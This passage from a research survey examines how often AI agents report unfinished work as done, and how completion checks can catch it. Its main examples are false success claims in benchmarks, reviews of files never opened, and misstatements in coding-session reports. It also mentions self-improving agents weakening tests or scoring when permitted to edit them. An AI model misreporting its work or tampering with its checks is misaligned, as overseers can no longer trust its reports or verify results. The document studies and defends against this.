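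Validation would be stronger if the harness also reran some earlier tasks after every edit. The edit to the bonus rule passed because the student retried only the task that had prompted it. Rerunning an old spreadsheet task could have exposed the damage, though reruns would add model calls to each edit.

Retiring bad skills requires a reliable record of which runs succeeded. *How a Biased Judge Silently Disables Skill Retirement in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that a system can stop retiring bad skills when its judge model marks too many failed runs as successful. Overall performance sometimes held steady, so the usual measures did not show that retirement had stopped working.

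The retirement rule matters as well. Zhang, Cui and colleagues score each skill by

*c* = (successes − failures) / uses,

and retire it if *c* is −0.10 or lower after at least 100 uses. In other words, a skill stays only if more than 45% of the runs that use it succeed. The formula makes no comparison with how the agent would have done without the skill. Suppose an agent solves a quarter of a set of hard problems unaided, and a skill raises that to 40%. The skill is clearly useful, but its score is −0.20 and the rule removes it. The system as a whole still improved a great deal under this rule, so the flaw was not fatal, but a comparison with similar tasks done without the skill would be fairer.

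A stricter rule, which retired skills after only 20 uses if *c* was zero or lower, did much worse. It left just two active skills, and the agent's success rate fell by 1.9 points over the experiment. Zhang, Cui and colleagues describe this as active harm, but the drop is equivalent to less than one of the 40 test problems. The larger loss was missing out on the 32.8-point gain that the agent achieved under the patient rule.

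Small samples explain part of this. A skill with a true success rate of 60% has about a one in four chance of succeeding ten times or fewer in its first 20 uses, in which case the strict rule deletes it. The patient rule deletes the same skill at its first check less than 1% of the time. But under the patient rule, a harmful skill can spoil many runs before it reaches 100 uses, and a skill that the agent uses once a month would take more than eight years to get there.

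SkillOps is more cautious and removes a little-used skill only if the library contains a duplicate. This protects important procedures that are rarely used, such as restoring a backup, but it also keeps rarely used procedures that have gone stale.

### Keeping, checking or deleting a doubtful skill

Let *q* be the probability that a skill is stale. Let *G* be what a valid skill gains compared with having no skill, and *L* what a stale one loses. Keeping the skill is better than deleting it if

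(1 − *q*)*G* > *qL*, or equivalently *q* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose a skill for formatting reports saves 10 minutes when it is valid and wastes 30 when it is stale. It is worth keeping as long as the chance that it is stale is below 25%. If a deployment skill also saves 10 minutes, but a stale version causes ten hours of trouble, the limit is about 1.6%. (All of these figures are illustrations.)

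Because this limit is so low, checking the skill makes more sense than deleting it. A reliable check is better than using the skill unchecked if it takes less time than *qL*, and better than deleting the skill if it takes less time than (1 − *q*)*G*. If the deployment skill has a 5% chance of being stale, these limits are 30 minutes and 9.5 minutes, so a reliable check is worth running if it takes less than 9.5 minutes.

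The measurements support keeping good skills, but they cover only half of this calculation. In the study by Duan and colleagues, the skills gave about the same quality as the source code and saved about 220,000 tokens per run. An agent given both the skills and the source code used 237,000 tokens, so checking a skill by rereading the source would use up most of the saving. Neither Duan and colleagues nor Fan, Tian and colleagues measured how much worse an agent performs with a stale skill than with none, so *L* is still a guess.

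The chance of staleness also varies. In the live test of SkillGuard, 22 of 49 skills had drifted, a share that would be far above the limit for the deployment skill. But the count includes even minor confirmed drift, and 49 skills are too few to give a general rate. A skill can also become unnecessary while the software stays the same, if a newer model works without the workaround it describes.

One simple check is to store the software version with each skill, as Duan and colleagues recommend. When the harness loads the skill, it can compare that version with the installed one and alert the model if they differ. This would miss changes to an online service that keeps the same version number, and it would flag many harmless updates. In the Flask case, though, the mismatch between 2.2.5 and 2.3.0 would have given the agent a reason to check the instructions for FLASK_ENV before following them.

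## How often do agents report unfinished work as done?

Published rates for this failure range from about 2% to more than 75%, mostly because the studies count different things. Some count failed runs in which the agent claimed success. Others count user complaints, or work reports with at least one false statement. The studies also cover different faults, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

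### Unmet requirements, false claims and invented work

A researcher can establish premature completion by comparing the task's requirements with the state of the environment when the harness closed the run as finished, even if the agent made no claim. False success requires a claim, which the researcher checks against the final state. Overclaiming concerns what the agent did during the run, so the researcher checks its report against the trajectory. If an agent reports that it ran the tests but the log contains no test run, it overclaimed, even if the code is correct.

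The agent in the refund example reported a false success but did not overclaim, because it had sent all three requests. The agent in Codex issue 6562 did overclaim, because it made up a browser check, whether or not the web application worked.

An agent can report unfinished work as done without intending to deceive, for example by repeating a wrapper's false "success", losing track of its work after compaction, or mistaking a passing test for a working feature.

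### False success in simulated apps and customer service

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) looked for false success in published runs from two benchmarks. In AppWorld, an agent ends a task by sending a status of "success" or "fail" to a simulated supervisor, and automatic tests then check the data in the apps. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they sent "success" every time they ended a task, so their status carried no information.

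With the other two designs, 1,879 failed runs ended with an explicit status, and in 1,425 of them (75.8%) that status was "success". Those 1,425 runs make up 71% of the runs that reported success, but only 41% of all 3,510 runs with these designs, many of which stopped without any status. All four models were old. The share of failures reported as successes ranged from 67% for Llama 3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder, with GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo in between.

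The runs on the second benchmark, tau2-bench, used newer models. Agents handle requests from simulated customers, and the benchmark compares the final database with the correct one. Advani sorted the failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message, counting phrases such as "has been cancelled" as claims of success and phrases such as "I cannot" as honest failure.

| Type of customer service | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
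|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The 616 false successes made up 36% of the failed runs but only 6% of all runs. Their share of each model's failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was 30% to 35% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and 40% to 50% for the two Gemini 3 models and GLM-5. In its written reasoning, Qwen tended to argue that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

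People agreed with the labels in 91.5% of 200 runs, but the method can still count a true statement as false. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight and get the refund on a gift card. If the agent cancels the flight but refunds a credit card, the run fails, and the accurate message "your flight has been cancelled" counts as a false success.

The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer can also operate and check the device. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only one of the three domains that works this way and it had just 15 false successes.

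### Reviews of files the agent never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured overclaiming on tasks that the agents could have completed. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios with 100 to 519 files each. Three involve code: a security audit, an infrastructure review and a decision on whether to release a payments service. The other two involve vetting mathematical proofs and planning a software team's next round of work. The prompts also ask the agent to explain how it scoped its review.

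The test was lenient, since a file counted as opened if a tool had returned even one line that appeared nowhere else in the scenario. Agents still left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each final report with the list of opened files. It found that in 52.8% of the incomplete reviews the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both misleading. In the remaining 19.6%, the agent admitted the gap.

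Each model completed 100 runs, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code scenarios and completed 40.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed to be complete | Gap not mentioned | Gap admitted | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 | 28 | 46 | 8 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 42 | 15 | 10 | 85% |
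| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 42 | 5 | 10 | 82% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 76% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 75% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 21 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59% |

The ranking changes if omissions don't count as misleading. Claude Opus 5 has the lowest misleading share, but it falsely claimed a complete review in 59% of its incomplete runs, compared with 10% for Grok 4.6. Grok usually didn't mention that its review was incomplete. This is less serious than a false statement, although the prompt had asked how the agent scoped its work.

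The scenarios contained planted defects, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects they should have found, compared with 32.4% for runs that opened every file. The false claim probably didn't cause the misses. Runs that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, at 76.8%, partly because many of them came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to find. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. The false claim does harm afterwards, because a user who believes it has no reason to check the files again.

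These rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus.

### When the agent hands work to subagents

Some harnesses let an agent delegate work to other agents, called subagents. Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models on the same scenarios in 1,200 further runs, telling the models to use subagents in half of the runs and not to use them in the other half.

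Delegation improved the reviews. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 of 600 to 195 of 600, and the share of planted defects that agents reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

The total number of misleading reports still fell from 276 to 183, because many more reviews were complete. The higher percentage also covers a different group of runs. Claude Opus 5, for example, had 28 incomplete reviews without subagents and six with them. An agent that receives only a summary from a subagent may not know that the subagent skipped a file, which would help explain its false claim and make it harder to avoid.

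### False claims of success and failure in robot tasks

Agents can also wrongly report failure. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs to control a simulated two-armed robot. Every combination of model and harness attempted each of 25 tasks three times. The agent could end an attempt with a "done" call in which it stated whether it had succeeded, and a hidden program checked the result without telling the agent.

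| Model and harness | Correct claim | False claim of success | False claim of failure | No claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 68 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5, reference harness | 50 | 13 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 42 | 11 | 1 | 21 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, reference harness | 23 | 6 | 0 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, reference harness | 18 | 19 | 0 | 38 |
| Grok 4.6, reference harness | 15 | 5 | 0 | 55 |
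| Kimi K3, reference harness | 13 | 7 | 0 | 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reference harness | 12 | 9 | 0 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reference harness | 4 | 1 | 0 | 70 |

Agents falsely claimed success 74 times and failure twice. This is partly because 491 attempts failed and only 184 succeeded, but the rates differ too. Agents claimed success in 15% of the failed attempts and failure in about 1% of the successful ones.

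Claude Sonnet 5 falsely claimed success only once, but it nearly always ran out of tool calls before it could claim anything, so the low count is no sign of good judgement. Among failed attempts that did end with a claim, GPT-6 Astra wrongly claimed success in 3 of 17. Claude Opus 5 did so in 13 of 27 with the reference harness and 11 of 23 with Claude Code, or 48% in both cases. The harness changed how often Opus made a claim, but there is no sign that it changed how often the claim was wrong. These counts are small and come from repeated attempts at the same tasks.

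### What developers encounter

Benchmarks can't show how often agents make false reports in ordinary work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real coding sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A language model extracted the episodes, and a second pass discarded nearly half because the conversation did not support them. Of the 16,118 episodes that remained, 22.58% included inaccurate self-reporting, such as a premature claim of success.

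The 22.58% figure is a share of complaints, not the share of sessions that contained a false report. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, or 18 per 100 sessions, and one session can contain several. It excludes false reports that the developer believed or worked around without complaining.

The share of complaints that involved self-reporting problems rose between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of these episodes per user message fell. But the rise was not statistically significant within either code-editor or command-line sessions alone. Command-line sessions, where self-reporting problems form a larger share of complaints, became more common in the data, which may explain part of the trend.

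Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found a much lower rate, with severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions. This figure is a share of sessions and leaves out less severe cases.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a far broader definition, which counts any report with at least one false or unsupported claim, even if the report is mostly accurate. The researchers took 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions that also supplied some of the data for Tang and colleagues. One researcher compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. They found that 162 reports, or 37.24%, met the definition.

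Yang and colleagues classified 339 such claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted or corrected. They found eleven types. Some claims fit more than one type, so the counts add up to slightly more than 339.

| Type of error | Claims | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity | 11 | The agent reported that the to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, but there were 10 |
| Wrong account of an action | 13 | It listed a button among seven places where it had added a tooltip, but the button had none |
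| Wrong result of a check | 21 | It kept only the summary line of a code checker's output and reported "All clean", which that line did not establish |
| Wrong source | 3 | It attributed a piece of page code to the wrong component |
| Wrong object | 13 | It edited a settings list and reported that the change would appear on a different card |
| Wrong version | 12 | It reported that a fix was in a set of changes that the project had merged an hour before the fix existed |
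| Incomplete work | 110 | It announced that all changes were in place, but some controls on the page still had the old text boxes |
| Unhandled condition | 71 | It raised a default limit from 100 results to 20,000, but the search page still requested 100 |
| Partial result treated as proof | 56 | A plugin passed a test with a simulated client, and the agent said it should start normally, but it hung |
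| Unsupported cause | 25 | It blamed one audio component for silent playback without ruling out the others |
| Incorrect technical rule | 17 | It claimed that a tool prints no completion message in trial runs, and the user produced one |

The three types that overstate what the work achieved account for 69.3% of the claims. In many of these cases, the agent made real edits and passed real tests but drew too broad a conclusion from them. The sample favours mistakes that a user could notice and an agent would admit, so it can't show how common each type is among reports that nobody questioned.

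### Can a second model recognise a false report?

Teams often use a language model to judge whether an agent succeeded. Advani tested how well such judges separate false successes from other runs, using a measure called AUROC. Pick one false success and one run from the comparison group at random. If *s* is how strongly the judge suspects each run, then

AUROC = P(*s* of the false success > *s* of the other run) + ½ P(the two are equal).

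A perfect judge scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means that the judge tends to suspect the wrong run.

On tau2-bench, the comparison group consisted of real successes. Advani tried five judge models with five prompts each. The best score, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could not see the agent's last message. Giving judges the full task specification did not raise the best score. Four of the five judges scored higher without the agent's last message, which supports Advani's explanation that judges take confident language as evidence of success.

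The best score on AppWorld was 0.54, but this result is much less informative. The comparison group consisted of honest failures, so all 200 runs had failed. The judges saw only a list of the agent's calls, with or without the task, and had to say whether the agent had completed the task. The right answer was always no, and a judge that gave it every time with equal confidence would score exactly 0.5. The low score therefore doesn't show that judges mistake AppWorld failures for successes.

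Advani also trained a simple classifier on word patterns in tau2-bench runs, and it reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. The study reports that this classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge when each may flag the same share of runs. But the published precision and recall figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of runs in the classifier's test and nearly half in the judge's. If half the runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that may flag only 10% of runs can find just a fifth of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, so comparing the classifier's 0.83 with the judge's 0.64 is fairer.

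Newer models given better evidence do much better. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the work reports and records of the work behind them, and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. It found 60% of those the researchers had identified, and 79% of its flags were correct. A version that looked for the error types in the table found 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. These figures cover individual claims in coding reports, so they don't overturn the tau2-bench result, but they are a reason not to extend it to every judge.

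### Which explanations can the studies separate?

Training is the most common explanation. Tang and colleagues suggest that it rewards working code and confident completion more than honest reporting, which is harder to measure. Smyth and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. If graders can't tell finished work from a convincing report, training rewards convincing reports even when the work is unfinished. Alternatively, the training tasks may be so easy that agents always do what they report, so they never learn the difference between doing the work and reporting it as done.

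None of the studies trained the same model in two ways, so they can't test this. Some outside evidence supports it. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and later rewarded models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. The change may have helped with impossible tasks but done little for long, tedious ones.

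Smyth and colleagues also expect false claims to become more likely as real completion takes more effort. The AppWorld results don't clearly support this. False successes made up 88.2% of failures on its easiest tasks and 70.1% on its hardest.

In OverclaimBench, context limits did not prevent the eight proprietary models from opening every file, since the largest scenario fills only 76% of the smallest context window. But an agent may still have been unable to remember which files it had opened, because tool calls and reasoning also take up space, and a harness can compact the conversation before the window is full.

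The prompts in OverclaimBench did not pressure agents to claim success, so agents can overclaim without such pressure. Wording can still affect the result, as the instruction to delegate did. The harness also adds instructions. Smyth and colleagues cite a user's bug report that Claude Code instructs only Opus 5 not to use subagents unless the user asks. Opus 5 did not delegate in the main test.

The evidence on missing harness checks is the thinnest. No study here ran the same agent with and without a check on its final claim. CodeActionBench ran Opus 5 in two harnesses, but they differ in many ways. The four open-weight models in OverclaimBench all ran in Claude Code, but their misleading shares ranged from 65% to 85%, so the harness doesn't explain all of the variation between models.

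Tang and colleagues also could not determine from field data why the agent was wrong in 48.17% of the episodes with inaccurate self-reporting, because a chat log can show that a claim is false without recording the state of the project or everything the agent's tools returned.

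## Why do completion checks accept unfinished work?

A completion check can be no more reliable than the evidence it uses. In the refund example, the harness accepted the model's "done" without any further check, but several common checks would also have accepted unfinished work.

| What the check does | Unfinished work it would accept |
|---|---|
| Takes the model's word | Three failed refunds, because the model reported all three as issued |
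| Tests a proxy, such as whether every tool call succeeded | The same three, because the wrapper marked each call "success" |
| Covers part of the request, such as order 101 only | A run that refunded order 101 and failed on the other two |
| Asks the same model to grade its work | Three failed refunds, because the model's context still contains three "success" results |

A harness can seem strict even when it relies on the model's own report that the work is done. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), a talk by two Anthropic employees, describes a Claude Code plugin that intercepts the agent's attempts to stop and sends it back to work until it gives an agreed completion phrase or reaches a maximum number of rounds. This helps when an agent pauses too soon, but an agent that wrongly judges its work finished can still give the phrase.

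A proxy is something easier to measure than the goal, such as whether the code compiles. Prabaker and Wilson mention a web application with a bug in the order of its routes, the rules that match each request to a piece of code. The code passed its unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately, but the bug could have broken the application in real use.

A completion check may follow the agent's own plan, in which case it will miss any requirement the plan left out. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELDA*, reviewed 55 studies and listed "Stopping Too Early" among 36 types of agent failure. They found that it can arise in planning as well as execution.

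### Anthropic's feature list

Long projects make partial coverage more likely, because an agent often works in separate sessions and starts each one with no memory of the last. Anthropic's November 2025 post *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes two problems with agents asked to build a web application from a short request, such as "build a clone of claude.ai". At first, the agent often tried to build everything at once, ran out of context and left a half-built feature that it had to work out in the next session. Later in the project, the agent would start a new session, see that much of the application existed and declare the job done.

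The later session could see what the earlier ones had built, but it had no record of what was missing. A one-line request doesn't specify what a finished chat application includes.

Anthropic's remedy was to have the first session write that specification. An "initializer" agent expanded the request into a file of over 200 features, such as opening a new chat and receiving a reply. Each entry had a description, a series of steps for testing it and a field that recorded whether it passed. Every feature started as failing. Prabaker and Wilson describe what each later session does:

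1. The agent reads a record of earlier progress.
2. It starts the application and runs a quick test to make sure that it still works.
3. It chooses one feature that does not yet pass.
4. It builds the feature and tries it out in a browser.
5. If the feature works, the agent saves the code and marks the feature as passing.
6. If any features still fail, the harness starts another session.

One failing entry is enough to keep the work going, so the harness no longer has to rely on an agent's impression of the whole project. The browser test is also important because, as *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* reports, agents often marked features as complete after unit tests even when the interface didn't work.

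The list also has weaknesses. The agent that builds a feature also marks it as passing, so a careless test produces a false entry that later sessions will trust. The agent could also damage the list. Anthropic chose JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite it than a text document, but they can still do so. Wilson adds that the initializer could write mistaken design decisions into the list, which later sessions then had to follow. These points all come from engineering experience, without measurements of how many premature endings the list prevents.

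### A separate builder and evaluator

Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026) reports that agents tend to praise their own work confidently, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. The new harness therefore used three agents: a planner to expand the request, a builder, and a separately instructed evaluator to grade the builder's work.

The builder worked on one feature at a time. Before writing code, it proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator could object to weak tests or missing cases. They exchanged files until they agreed on a contract. The contract for one part of a video game maker had 27 criteria. The evaluator then tested the finished application in a browser, as a user would, and scored it on several measures. If any score fell below its threshold, the builder had to try again.

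This harness and a single agent received the same request for a game maker. The single agent produced an application that looked plausible, but the characters in its games did not respond to the keyboard. The harness produced a playable game, although a high wall blocked the way through one level.

This comparison uses one run each of the harness and the single agent, which differed in more than the evaluator. The planner had turned a one-sentence request into 16 features, so the builder also had a much fuller description of the task. The harness run cost over 20 times as much as the single-agent run, and Prabaker puts it at about six hours and $200.

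Separating the evaluator from the builder did not by itself make the evaluator strict. In early runs it found real defects, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. This fits the poor scores of untuned judge models on tau2-bench. Over several rounds, the author read the evaluator's logs, looked for decisions a person would have made differently, and changed the evaluator's instructions. Anthropic argues for a separate evaluator on the grounds that making one sceptical is much easier than making a builder critical of its own work.

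Even the improved evaluator missed bugs in parts of the application that it had not explored thoroughly. When the harness built a music program, the evaluator could set the tempo and add a drum track, but it could not judge the result because it could not hear it. Prabaker and Wilson report that the music was poor.

For the music program, the author used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and moved the evaluation to the end of each build. The evaluator first found that users could not drag clips along the timeline, and in the next round that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound. Both times, the builder had handed over work with central features missing. The author found that the evaluator had become an unnecessary expense on easier parts of a build, and recommends using one only where the model can't yet do the task reliably alone.

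Coding products have begun to separate the agent that does the work from the one that decides whether it is done. VentureBeat reported in 2026 on one example, a Claude Code feature called goals. Brownell, a commentator quoted in the article, recommends the feature for work with a verifiable end state, such as repairing a broken test suite, but prefers a human decision for work that needs design judgement.

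### When stopping early scores higher

An agent may also stop early because the scoring used to train it, or to choose its harness, favours stopping. Suppose a completed task scores 1, a failed one scores 0 and each step deducts 0.01. If an agent has a 50% chance of success now and ten more steps would raise that to 58%, continuing would add 0.08 to its expected score but deduct 0.10, so it scores higher on average by stopping.

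- If it stops, its expected score from here is 0.50.
- If it continues, its expected score is 0.58 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.48.

Stopping scores higher, although continuing would complete more tasks. Continuing would be better only if each step cost less than 0.008.

A lenient check strengthens the incentive to stop early. If the scorer accepts 30% of unfinished work, stopping scores 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.65 and continuing scores 0.58 + 0.30 × 0.42 − 0.10 = 0.606. The advantage of stopping more than doubles, from 0.02 to 0.044, because some of the tasks that the extra steps would have completed now pass without them.

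Stopping is the right decision if ten steps really cost the user more than an 8-point better chance of success. The agent should then report that the work may be incomplete. But a score of 1 for success and 0 for everything else gives it no reason to do that, since an honest report of failure earns the same as a false "done". If a false "done" instead costs *w*, and an honest report still scores 0, claiming success with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of

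*p* − *w*(1 − *p*),

which is positive only if *p* > *w* / (1 + *w*). With *w* = 3, the agent should claim success only when it is more than 75% sure. (All of these figures are illustrations.)

### Evidence from training

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and receives a score for each. In most reinforcement learning, the environment decides when an attempt ends, for example when a player loses a game. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that a language model usually ends its own attempt by producing an end marker. The model therefore also learns when to stop, and any length penalty can affect that.

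*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) shows why a fixed penalty causes trouble. Let Acc(*L*) be a model's accuracy when it reasons for *L* tokens, and suppose accuracy rises until it levels off at length *L*\*. With a penalty of *λ* per token, the score is

Acc(*L*) − *λL*,

and it is highest where one more token adds exactly *λ* to accuracy. At *L*\* another token adds nothing. Any positive penalty therefore puts the best-scoring length below *L*\*, where accuracy is lower. The proof doesn't establish how much lower, and a small penalty may remove only tokens that were nearly useless. The proposed remedy is to reward length early in training and penalise it only after accuracy has stopped improving.

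Other training methods also limit the incentive to stop too soon. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a system that caps the reward for shorter correct answers to prevent "length collapse" early in training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) tested a penalty that starts only after 12,000 tokens and applies only to correct answers, so shortening a wrong answer doesn't raise the reward. It did no better than interrupting long reasoning with an instruction to answer. *ESTAR* (2026) rewards the model for stopping at the earliest point where it can still give the right answer. During training, it forces an answer at each point where the model proposes to stop and compares it with the known correct one.

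These methods concern how long a model reasons before it answers. They show that developers take the incentive seriously, but extending this evidence to agents that leave tasks half done is still an inference.

### Evidence from automated harness search

Some systems now improve a harness automatically. They run an agent on a set of tasks, look for common failures, change the harness code and keep the changes that raise the score. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys these systems and reports that premature stopping is among the most common failures in coding and command-line tasks. The systems repeatedly create checks that run before the agent may stop, and these checks produce some of the largest gains. Optimizing a harness for success rate can therefore reduce premature stopping, as long as the score measures success accurately.

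Shah and Kathrotia list a sudden increase in early exits as a warning sign that changes to different parts of a harness conflict. They also cite an audit in which self-improving agents often weakened the tests or the scoring when they had permission to edit them, in which case a higher score reflects a worse check. They recommend keeping the scoring code and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox, so that the agent can neither inspect hidden tests nor alter its own logs.

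A small experiment also tested agents on fixing bugs in Python projects. An exit counted as unverified if the agent finished without changing anything or without running a test after its last change. On 20 tasks from a project that the search had not used, a simple harness had three such exits. A version with a written rule against unverified exits had six, and a version whose code blocked them had none.

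The experiment shows that an agent can ignore a written rule, but not that such rules do harm, since the difference between three and six could easily be chance. The version with the rule used about half as many tokens per task as the simple harness, which suggests that its runs ended sooner.

The blocking code required an actual change, files that compiled and a successful test run. With this code and several other improvements, the agent solved 16 of 40 tasks, compared with two for the simple harness. The other 24 tasks remained unsolved, although no run in this experiment bypassed the check. Some of these runs may have reached the turn limit, but a successful test run also doesn't guarantee that the bug is fixed.

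The experiment also shows the trade-off between token use and persistence. A harness without a token limit raised the maximum number of turns from 12 to 28 and solved 17 of the 40 tasks. The harness with the limit solved only one fewer, so the limit did little harm here, while the harness without it used almost ten times as many tokens per task.

### Evidence-carrying termination

A stricter check would require proof for every claim in the agent's final answer. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, calls this approach evidence-carrying termination. It works as follows:

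1. Before the run, a contract sets out the values that the answer must contain. For each value, it states which records and dates the evidence must cover, how many pieces of evidence are necessary and which calculations the agent may use. The agent can't write or change the contract during the run.
2. During the run, trusted code creates a receipt for each tool call. The receipt identifies the call, records whether it succeeded and what it covered, and stores digital fingerprints of the request and reply.
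3. When the agent wants to stop, it submits a certificate. For each required value, the certificate gives the agent's claim, the receipts that support it and the calculation that produced it.
4. A verifier, which is ordinary code with no language model, checks that the certificate belongs to this task and these receipts. It also checks that no required value is missing and that every receipt exists, succeeded and covers the right records.
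5. The verifier repeats each calculation from the receipts and compares the result with the agent's claim. Liu calls this deterministic replay, because the same inputs always give the same result.
6. If every check passes, the verdict is "complete". Otherwise it is "continue", with the reasons.

A separate part of the harness, not the verifier, determines whether the agent can still recover, because a failed certificate does not prove that the task is impossible.

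Suppose the shop asks an agent how much it refunded on orders 101, 102 and 103. The contract requires a total, one receipt for each order and a simple sum. If the receipts contain refunds of £20, £35 and £45, the verifier accepts £100. It rejects £110, because the sum doesn't match, and it rejects a certificate that cites only two orders. It would also reject the original run, in which the wrapper returned three empty results, because there would be no amounts to add. (The amounts are an illustration.)

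Liu first tested the verifier on saved agent runs from artificial tasks, such as looking up a value or comparing two periods. Each of the 36 test tasks had one sound version, which a check should accept, and eight versions with a deliberate fault, such as a missing value, evidence about the wrong record or a tool error inside an apparently successful reply.

| Check | Faulty runs accepted (of 288) | Sound runs refused (of 36) |
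|---|---|---|
| Accept the model's completion signal | 252 | 0 |
| Ask the model to check itself | 252 | 0 |
| Rules from an existing harness's critic | 252 | 0 |
| Language model that sees the full record | 56 | 18 |
| Compare the outcome with the known answer | 144 | 0 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 0 |

Asking the model to check its own work was no better than accepting its claim that the work was finished. The language model given the full record accepted far fewer faulty runs, but it also rejected half of the sound ones.

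The perfect score for evidence-carrying termination warrants some caution. Liu chose faults that match the verifier's rules, which favours the method, and acknowledges this. A faulty run also doesn't always have a wrong answer. The check that had access to the right answers accepted half of the faulty runs, which suggests that many had a correct answer with bad evidence. For a user who only needs the answer, accepting those runs would do less harm than the table implies.

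The second test let agents continue after a rejection. Liu started each of 22 new tasks from both a finished state and an unfinished one, and repeated each case three times. The "controller" is the critic from the first test plus the part of its harness that can attempt a recovery.

| Check | Unsupported endings from an unfinished state (of 66) | Supported completions (of 132) | Finished work refused (of 66) | Decision turns per run |
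|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing critic | 47 | 84 | 0 | 1.02 |
| Critic with controller | 40 | 92 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Language model that sees the full record | 18 | 64 | 21 | 2.34 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 97 | 0 | 1.99 |

Evidence-carrying termination prevented every unsupported ending without reducing the number of completed tasks. The difference between 97 and 92 is too small to show that it increased completions. Each run used an average of 0.9 more turns and about 4,650 more tokens than with the controller, adding a quarter of a cent to the cost.

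The check can't do the missing work, however, and 35 of the 132 runs still did not reach a supported completion. The test included three kinds of fault that the first test did not. The verifier accepted none of the 18 unfinished runs with these faults, while the controller accepted six. These results come from one model set-up on artificial tasks, and nobody had independently reproduced them when Liu published the study.

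### What the guarantee leaves out

Liu's guarantee holds only if the contract states everything the answer must establish and the receipts are honest. A "complete" verdict then means that every required value is present and follows from valid evidence in the record, but not that the record itself is true.

Both conditions can fail in the refund example. If the shop also wanted each customer to receive an email, but the contract mentions only the total, the verifier accepts a run in which nobody received one. If a wrapper turns an error into a plausible amount, such as £35, the receipt contains that false amount and the calculation still works. Fingerprints can show whether someone changed a record later, but not whether it was originally correct. The harness would need separate evidence from the payments system to check that. Chen, Wang and colleagues specify a repair for the AppWorld payment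 run that also depends on evidence of an actual request.

Writing the contract is probably the hardest part outside a test. Liu's tasks have clear answers, and the permitted calculations are simple, such as sums, rankings and differences. But a request to "build a chat application" must first be turned into a list of requirements, and Anthropic's experience shows that a model can write mistakes into that list, which a strict verifier then enforces. A calculation also can't establish that an application is pleasant to use, so a person or another model will still have to judge some requirements.

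### The cost of refusing finished work

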